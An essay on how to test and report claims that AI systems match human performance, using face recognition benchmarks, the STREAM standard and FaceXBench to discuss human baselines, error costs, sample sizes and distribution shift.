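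Models that solve well-defined problems can fail when a Problem departs slightly from that form. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard engineering problems. Yet models could also identify that a flawed problem had no solution and still report it as solved. Similarly, a police face search with no threshold returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the database. A benchmark cannot reveal this defect if every question has an answer, just as a face recognition test cannot if the gallery always contains the right face.

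*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from recent physics papers, warns that getting the right number does not establish that the argument behind it is valid. Checking the answer may therefore be enough for an engineer who needs only the number, but not for a theorist who wants to build on the argument.

Where checking is cheap, a model can be useful long before it equals a professional. Suppose a worker tries the model first, checks the result and does the job by hand if it is no good. Let d be the time the job takes by hand, c the time needed to run the model and check its work, and p the chance that the work is acceptable. The expected time is

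c + (1 − p) × d

which is less than d whenever p is greater than c/d. For a seven-hour GDPval task with an hour of checking, the model saves time if it succeeds more than one time in seven. At a success rate of 47.6 percent, the average job takes 4.7 hours instead of seven.

The calculation assumes that the worker can recognise bad work. GDPval's graders took more than an hour over each comparison and still disagreed with one another 29 percent of the time. If checking takes as long as doing the job, as it may for a long legal analysis or an unfamiliar piece of code, c/d reaches 1 and even a perfect model saves no time unless the worker trusts it enough to skip the check.

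## How to test and report a claim of human-level performance

DeepFace scored within a fraction of a point of the online workers, and Microsoft's raters scored its translations level with a person's. Both measurements were accurate, but the term "human level" did not specify which people the system had equalled, at what task or under what conditions. Several groups have since published rules for reporting these details.

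### Published guidance

Nearly every American bill to regulate face recognition has called for accuracy tests. *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to run them. It followed a Stanford University workshop of computer scientists, lawyers, companies, officials and campaigners. Erik Learned-Miller, who co-created Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), co-signed the paper.

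The Stanford protocol distinguishes two reasons why a system may do worse in use than in a test. The first is domain shift, its term for distribution shift, such as when the photographs are darker or blurrier. The second is institutional shift, a change in how people use the output, which can occur even when the photographs stay the same. For example, Amazon recommended that police using its Rekognition software apply a confidence threshold of 99 percent, but one sheriff's office said it neither set nor used a threshold. Two police forces could therefore run the same software on the same photographs and get very different results. Testers can find domain shift by using new photographs, but they have to study how staff use the output to find institutional shift.

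The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of AI models rather than face recognition, and addresses human comparisons in more detail. It has 28 criteria, and a developer can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. A developer who compares a model with people must describe the people and give their scores. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. All of this must appear in the model's own report, even if someone else collected the human data. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely.

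Much of STREAM's advice on baselines draws on K. Wei and colleagues (2025). They recommend calculating in advance how many people a study needs, because samples in machine learning have often been too small. They also warn that a test written for a model may not suit people, and that shortening it to save money may make scores hard to compare. They note that some developers claim a model scores "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise.

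Published results fall far short of these standards. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and sorted their 730 recommendations into five stages, from designing a test to publishing its results. They then built a public tool that shows which details are missing from about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. Some of those differences may come from legitimate choices of set-up, but readers can't check that without the settings.

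The tool also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4 percent on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a version of that benchmark.

### Choosing the people and the conditions

None of these documents gives a full procedure for testing and reporting a claim of human-level performance, but together with the face recognition record they suggest one. The tester first names the people whose work the system would do or support. For a police search these are the reviewers who would otherwise check the photographs, and for a medical chatbot they might be nurses on a telephone advice line. The tester has to choose this group before seeing the system's score. Otherwise the tester can easily pick a group that the system beats, since the same face recognition network could equal students and fall far below forensic examiners. The report should also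 show how widely individuals varied, because an average can hide excellent and very poor performers.

People and machine should then have the same information, time and tools, or the report should state how these differed. STREAM gives an invented example in which a model scores 47.3 percent with the standard set-up, and 63.7 percent with extra software, more time and the best of five attempts at each question. Experts in the example average 62 percent, so the set-up determines whether the model scores below or above them.

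The higher figure would be a poor basis for a claim if the experts had only one attempt each. When a tester marks five answers and keeps the best, someone with an even chance of answering each question correctly would score

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 percent

if the attempts were independent. The best of five is useful for finding out what a model might be able to do, which is the purpose of a test for dangerous knowledge. It doesn't show how the model compares with a person who must answer once.

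Test conditions should depend on the claim. If the claim is about professional work, each side should have its usual tools, even if those tools differ. A doctor normally has reference books and a model normally has a search engine, and a comparison without them measures memory instead. If the claim is about a particular ability, such as comparing two faces, the tester should remove any clues that only one side can use.

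### Pricing the errors

A tester who compares people and machines by accuracy treats every error as equally serious. To do better, the tester needs the cost of each kind of error and the share of cases in which it can occur. For face verification, let s be the share of comparisons that show the same person, and let Cₘ and C_f be the costs of a missed match and a false match. The average cost per comparison is

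s × FNMR × Cₘ + (1 − s) × FMR × C_f

Suppose 99 percent of the people who arrive at a secure building are staff and the rest are strangers posing as staff. The building's system has a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5.9 percent. A guard makes each kind of error 1 percent of the time. Turning away a member of staff costs $2 in lost time, and the table gives two possible costs for admitting a stranger.

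| | Accuracy on a balanced test | Cost per arrival if a stranger costs $10,000 | Cost per arrival if a stranger costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 97% | $0.22 | $0.12 |
| **Guard** | 99% | $1.02 | $0.03 |

The guard is more accurate and is the better choice for an ordinary office, but the system is a much better choice for a laboratory that stores pathogens. A claim that the system had or had not reached human level would not help either buyer choose.

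Once the buyer has decided how serious each kind of error is, the tester can find the threshold that minimizes the total harm from errors and compare people and the machine there. People have no threshold to set, but they can rate their confidence, as the forensic examiners did. The tester can then count a pair as a match only when the person is more confident that it is one, which brings people's false match rate closer to the system's.

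### Choosing the size of the test

Microsoft's definition of parity as the lack of a significant difference rewarded small tests. A better rule reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the tester chooses a margin δ, the largest shortfall that would not matter in use. The machine counts as equal to people only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for

machine's score − people's score

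lies above −δ. A small test has a wide interval and will usually fail.

The margin also determines how many questions the test needs. If the machine's true score is m and the people's is h, and the two are in fact equal, an 80 percent chance of passing takes about

7.84 × [m(1 − m) + h(1 − h)] / δ²

questions for each side. When both score 90 percent, a margin of five points requires about 560 questions and a margin of two points about 3,500. Giving both sides the same questions usually reduces the number, because some questions are hard for everyone.

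Adding questions to a test doesn't make up for testing too few people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five people has a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points, however long the test is. With 50 people, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

Rare errors are harder to test for. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 comparisons of different people's faces, with no false matches, to support a claim that the false match rate is below 1 in 100,000. A person who spent ten seconds on each pair would need more than 800 hours. Nobody is likely to measure human performance at that rate directly, so a claim that software equals people there has no adequate baseline. Testers can instead give people and the software pairs of lookalikes chosen by a different program, and limit the claim to pairs of that kind.

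Each demographic group needs a large enough sample of its own. A developer who wants a two-point margin for each of six groups needs about 3,500 questions per group, or 21,000 in total. The human baseline has to cover the same groups, since people's accuracy also varies with the faces they judge. Ho and colleagues want suppliers to publish performance by demographic group and image quality with every release. For a language model, the corresponding groups might be languages or types of request.

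### Changing the data

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, distinguish three main causes of distribution shift, and the face recognition record has an example of each. Selection bias arises when the chosen inputs do not represent those in use, as with LFW's mostly frontal press photographs. A spurious correlation is a link that holds in one set of data but not in another, such as the same tennis court appearing behind a player in two pictures. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. For example, when fewer people in a crowd are wanted, most alerts can be false even if both of the system's error rates stay the same.

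A tester should vary these conditions one at a time, because a single "difficult" test does not show what caused a failure. The most relevant data come from the place where the system will be used. For an office entry system, Ho and colleagues suggest taking pictures with the building's camera and checking the software's answers against the known identities of the staff. The buyer should withhold some of these pictures from the supplier and set a pass mark before the system goes into use.

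They also propose a way for buyers to inspect private training data without letting the supplier choose flattering examples. For each photograph, the supplier publishes a code that reveals nothing about the picture. The buyer picks codes at random, and the supplier must show the matching photographs.

The test should also use the product the buyer will receive. According to *Resaro's Performance and Robustness Evaluation*, a case study from a testing company, some suppliers do not sell customers the algorithm they submitted to NIST. Standard benchmarks are designed for powerful servers, but Resaro's client needed software that ran on small devices near the cameras.

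### Repeating the test and adding the users

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough. Under STREAM, developers report the number of runs and the uncertainty of the average score. According to STREAM, the maximum score is likely to be informative too, because a single dangerous answer about a biological weapon could do harm. For professional work that must be dependable, the useful figure is the share of tasks the model gets right on every run, which can be well below its score on a single run. The human participants should also repeat some tasks, because people are inconsistent too.

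The next step is a trial with users. Ho and colleagues recommend A/B tests, in which chance decides what each user sees, and describe three for police line-ups:

- Tell some reviewers, but not others, that software selected the candidate. If those who know are readier to declare a match, they are relying on the machine too much.
- Shuffle the confidence scores. A reviewer who takes uncertainty into account should respond to the changed scores.
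- Send a random share of cases through the old procedure, without face recognition, and compare the decisions.

The last of these comes closest to showing whether the organisation does better with the system than without it, which is what a buyer needs to know. Shuffling scores in a live criminal case could put an innocent person at risk, so police would need staged cases for that test.

Larger field experiments can measure final outcomes such as crime rates, but they are expensive and can mislead. If convictions rose after a police force adopted face recognition, the software might be finding more offenders, or juries might be trusting it too much. Ho and colleagues therefore favour outcomes that testers can observe immediately, such as whether a reviewer accepts a wrong candidate. These outcomes are easier to interpret but cannot show whether the system reduces crime.

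A result from this procedure applies to one version of a system, with stated settings, on a stated date. The Stanford protocol treats any change to the model or its training data as a new release, so the user may have to test the system again.

### DeepFace's claim, rewritten

The DeepFace paper described the system as closely approaching human-level performance. A version limited to what the experiment showed might read:

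In 2014, a combination of DeepFace networks judged whether pairs of news photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild showed the same person. It was right for 97.35 percent (standard error 0.25 points) of 6,000 pairs, half of which were matches. The averaged answers of ten untrained online workers were right for 97.53 percent of the pairs when they saw little more than the faces, and for 99.20 percent when they saw whole photographs. Some workers probably recognised the celebrities. The test does not establish accuracy at strict false match limits, in database searches, on poorer photographs or for separate demographic groups.

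Facebook's researchers could have written this without a new experiment, since the figures for whole photographs had been public since 2009. The statement still reports an impressive result on ordinary press pictures. It omits the word "human-level" because the experiment had no score for an individual human, and it includes the result for whole photographs, on which people did clearly better.

To support the stronger claim that DeepFace matched a typical person, the researchers would have needed the workers' individual scores on unfamiliar faces. They would have needed to test passport officers before claiming that it performed as well as they do. No result on LFW could have shown that the system was ready to sell, as the benchmark's curators have warned.

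### An audit of FaceXBench

General-purpose AI models can now answer questions about photographs, which has led to new comparisons with people on tasks involving faces. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 such models on 5,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. On the 800 questions about face recognition, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70 percent and people averaged 65.5 percent. A company could accurately report from this result that its model had outperformed humans at face recognition.

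The 800 questions cover two very different tasks. In 300 of them, the model or person has to identify a celebrity. The other 500 are about matching, for example finding which of several photographs shows the same person as the first one. The published totals make it possible to separate the two:

| Who or what answered | All 800 questions | 300 on celebrities | 500 on matching |
|---|---|---|---|
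| Specialised vision models | 81.9% | 63.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0% | 63.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 69.1% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| InternVL2-76B | 66.6% | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| **People** | 65.5% | 32.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 28.0% | 72.2% |

Three general models beat the people overall, but none came within ten points of them on matching. On celebrities, the people scored only slightly above the 29 percent expected from guessing, because they did not know who many of them were. Celebrities had given people an unfair advantage in LFW, but here they put people at a disadvantage.

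The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions. If w is the share about celebrities, Gemini's lead over the people in percentage points is

30.3 × w − 11.0 × (1 − w)

This is positive only when w is above about 27 percent. In FaceXBench, w is 37.5 percent. Border officers don't have to name film stars in their work, so a border agency should set w to zero, which puts people ahead by 11 points.

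The human baseline is also weak. It comes from five graduate students, and Narayan and colleagues report only the students' average score. If the students' scores had a standard deviation of just 5 points, the 95 percent margin of error on that average would be about 6 points, more than Gemini's overall lead of 4.5. Under the same assumption, the students' 11-point lead on matching would be fairly secure, at least as a comparison with graduate students.

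GPT-4o's score of 28 percent on celebrities may partly measure refusals. OpenAI trains its models to avoid some requests about people's faces, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong when the model said it did not know who a person was or could not tell whether two pictures showed the same person. A report should count refusals separately, because getting no answer affects a user differently from getting a false name.

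Instructions also affected scores. Asking a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to reason step by step lowered its face recognition score by almost 17 points. The benchmark did not measure a false match rate, so its results don't show how any of these models would behave in a search of a large database.

Narayan and colleagues stressed that people averaged 70.3 percent across all 5,000 questions and the best model 57.9 percent, and they did not claim that Gemini had reached human level. Their data support the statement that Gemini 1.5 Pro was far better than five graduate students at identifying celebrities but worse than them at matching faces, and that specialised software outperformed both at matching. Even this statement applies only to a 2024 model, which Google has since replaced several times.

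### Objections to stricter tests

Good human baselines take a lot of expert time. The forensic examiners in the 2018 study were willing to judge only 20 pairs in three months. The average GDPval task takes an expert seven hours, so one human attempt at each of the 220 published tasks would take about 1,540 hours. A company that releases a model every few months cannot pay for that much work each time.

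One set of human results can serve many models as long as the questions stay secret and the conditions stay the same. STREAM points out that human performance is a steadier standard than the latest rival model. A developer who can't afford experts can publish a score without any human comparison. High costs justify making a narrower claim, but not presenting students or online workers as a substitute for professionals.

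A more serious difficulty is that developers may have replaced the model by the time researchers have recruited participants, run a trial and published it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, they compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general ability. The tested models trailed by a median of 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

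That figure is less certain than its two decimal places imply. It relies heavily on estimated dates, because only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full gave the date of testing. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical gap could be larger, since researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully.

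The wording of the papers made the problem worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 21.2 percent of full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether that feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests a small, cheap model without reasoning or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who read only the abstract could reasonably, but perhaps wrongly, conclude that the best available model would fail too.

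Several weak settings could combine to produce a very low score. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, each of nine choices, such as the model's tier or its access to tools, preserves 90 percent of the best possible performance. If the effects multiply, the result is

0.9⁹ ≈ 39 percent

of what the best system could do. Real settings interact, and a good choice in one can compensate for a poor choice in another, so this is not an estimate for any actual study.

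The conclusions of an outdated test may still hold. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the studies with newer models, so they do not know how many conclusions would change. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting versions and settings. Putting the model's name and the test date in the abstract would take almost no effort and prevent many of the misreadings they describe.

Researchers can also design trials to continue when the model changes. A clinic that randomly assigns patients to a chatbot or ordinary care can replace the model and continue the trial, analysing each version separately. Findings about users may also stay relevant longer than a model's score. People who leave out important symptoms will probably keep doing so, although a newer model might ask better questions.

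The third objection is that demanding tests can make AI look worse than it is, as has happened repeatedly. Megvii showed people only the photographs that its machine had failed on, and correct physics solutions were initially marked wrong because the answer keys were faulty. A test may also require perfection from a machine when people fall well short of it. METR avoided this in its study of computer code by having maintainers judge changes written by people as well as those written by AI. The remedy is to give people the same hard test and to choose its questions without regard to which ones either people or the machine got wrong.

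Some critics object to the emphasis on performance. Ho and colleagues printed a dissenting view that their paper neglected the harm done by face recognition, and that governments should impose an outright ban on police use. Ho and colleagues accept that accuracy does not settle whether a use is right, and note that a more accurate system can be a greater threat to privacy. Even a well-supported claim of human-level performance therefore does not establish whether a police force should use the software.

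### Where the comparison with face recognition is weak

Face recognition software does one narrow job, and its error rates are comparable across products. A general-purpose model can translate a contract, write a program and advise a patient. An overall claim of human-level performance for such a model rests on an average over a chosen set of tasks, and that choice can determine the result, as the share of celebrity questions did in FaceXBench. The average is informative only if the tasks and their weights match a real workload. Otherwise, testers need to make a separate claim for each task.

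Most users of a language model also have no threshold to adjust. A company has something similar if it sends the model's less confident answers to staff. It can then balance wrong answers that reach the customer against right answers that staff check needlessly, and estimate the cost of each, as a building manager would for face recognition errors at the door. But a legal brief can be wrong in many ways, from a clumsy sentence to an invented case, and two error rates cannot describe them all.

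The right answer is also less certain in writing than in face recognition. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, even if the label is sometimes wrong, but whether a translation reads well is partly a matter of taste. A claim of human-level writing therefore depends on who judged the writing as well as on who took the test.

The Stanford protocol assumes a buyer with identifiable staff and cameras, but a chatbot may serve doctors, students and frightened patients on the same day. A trial with one of these groups is weak evidence of how the chatbot will perform with the others. No developer can test every combination of user and task, so organisations that adopt a model will have to do some of the testing themselves.

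The history of face recognition may make people too pessimistic about language models in one respect. Unlike a face matcher, which cannot ask for a better photograph or respond to criticism of its answer, a language model can ask for missing facts, run a calculation or revise its work. A better procedure may therefore fix a failure that would require new software in a face recognition system. A test that allows only one attempt can miss these abilities.

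Language models can also change faster than face recognition systems. The UK police searched their database with an old face recognition algorithm long after better versions existed, so a test of that algorithm stayed relevant for years. The supplier of an online model can replace it overnight without the customer installing anything. Unless the customer can keep using the same version, even a careful trial may describe a system that is no longer in use.
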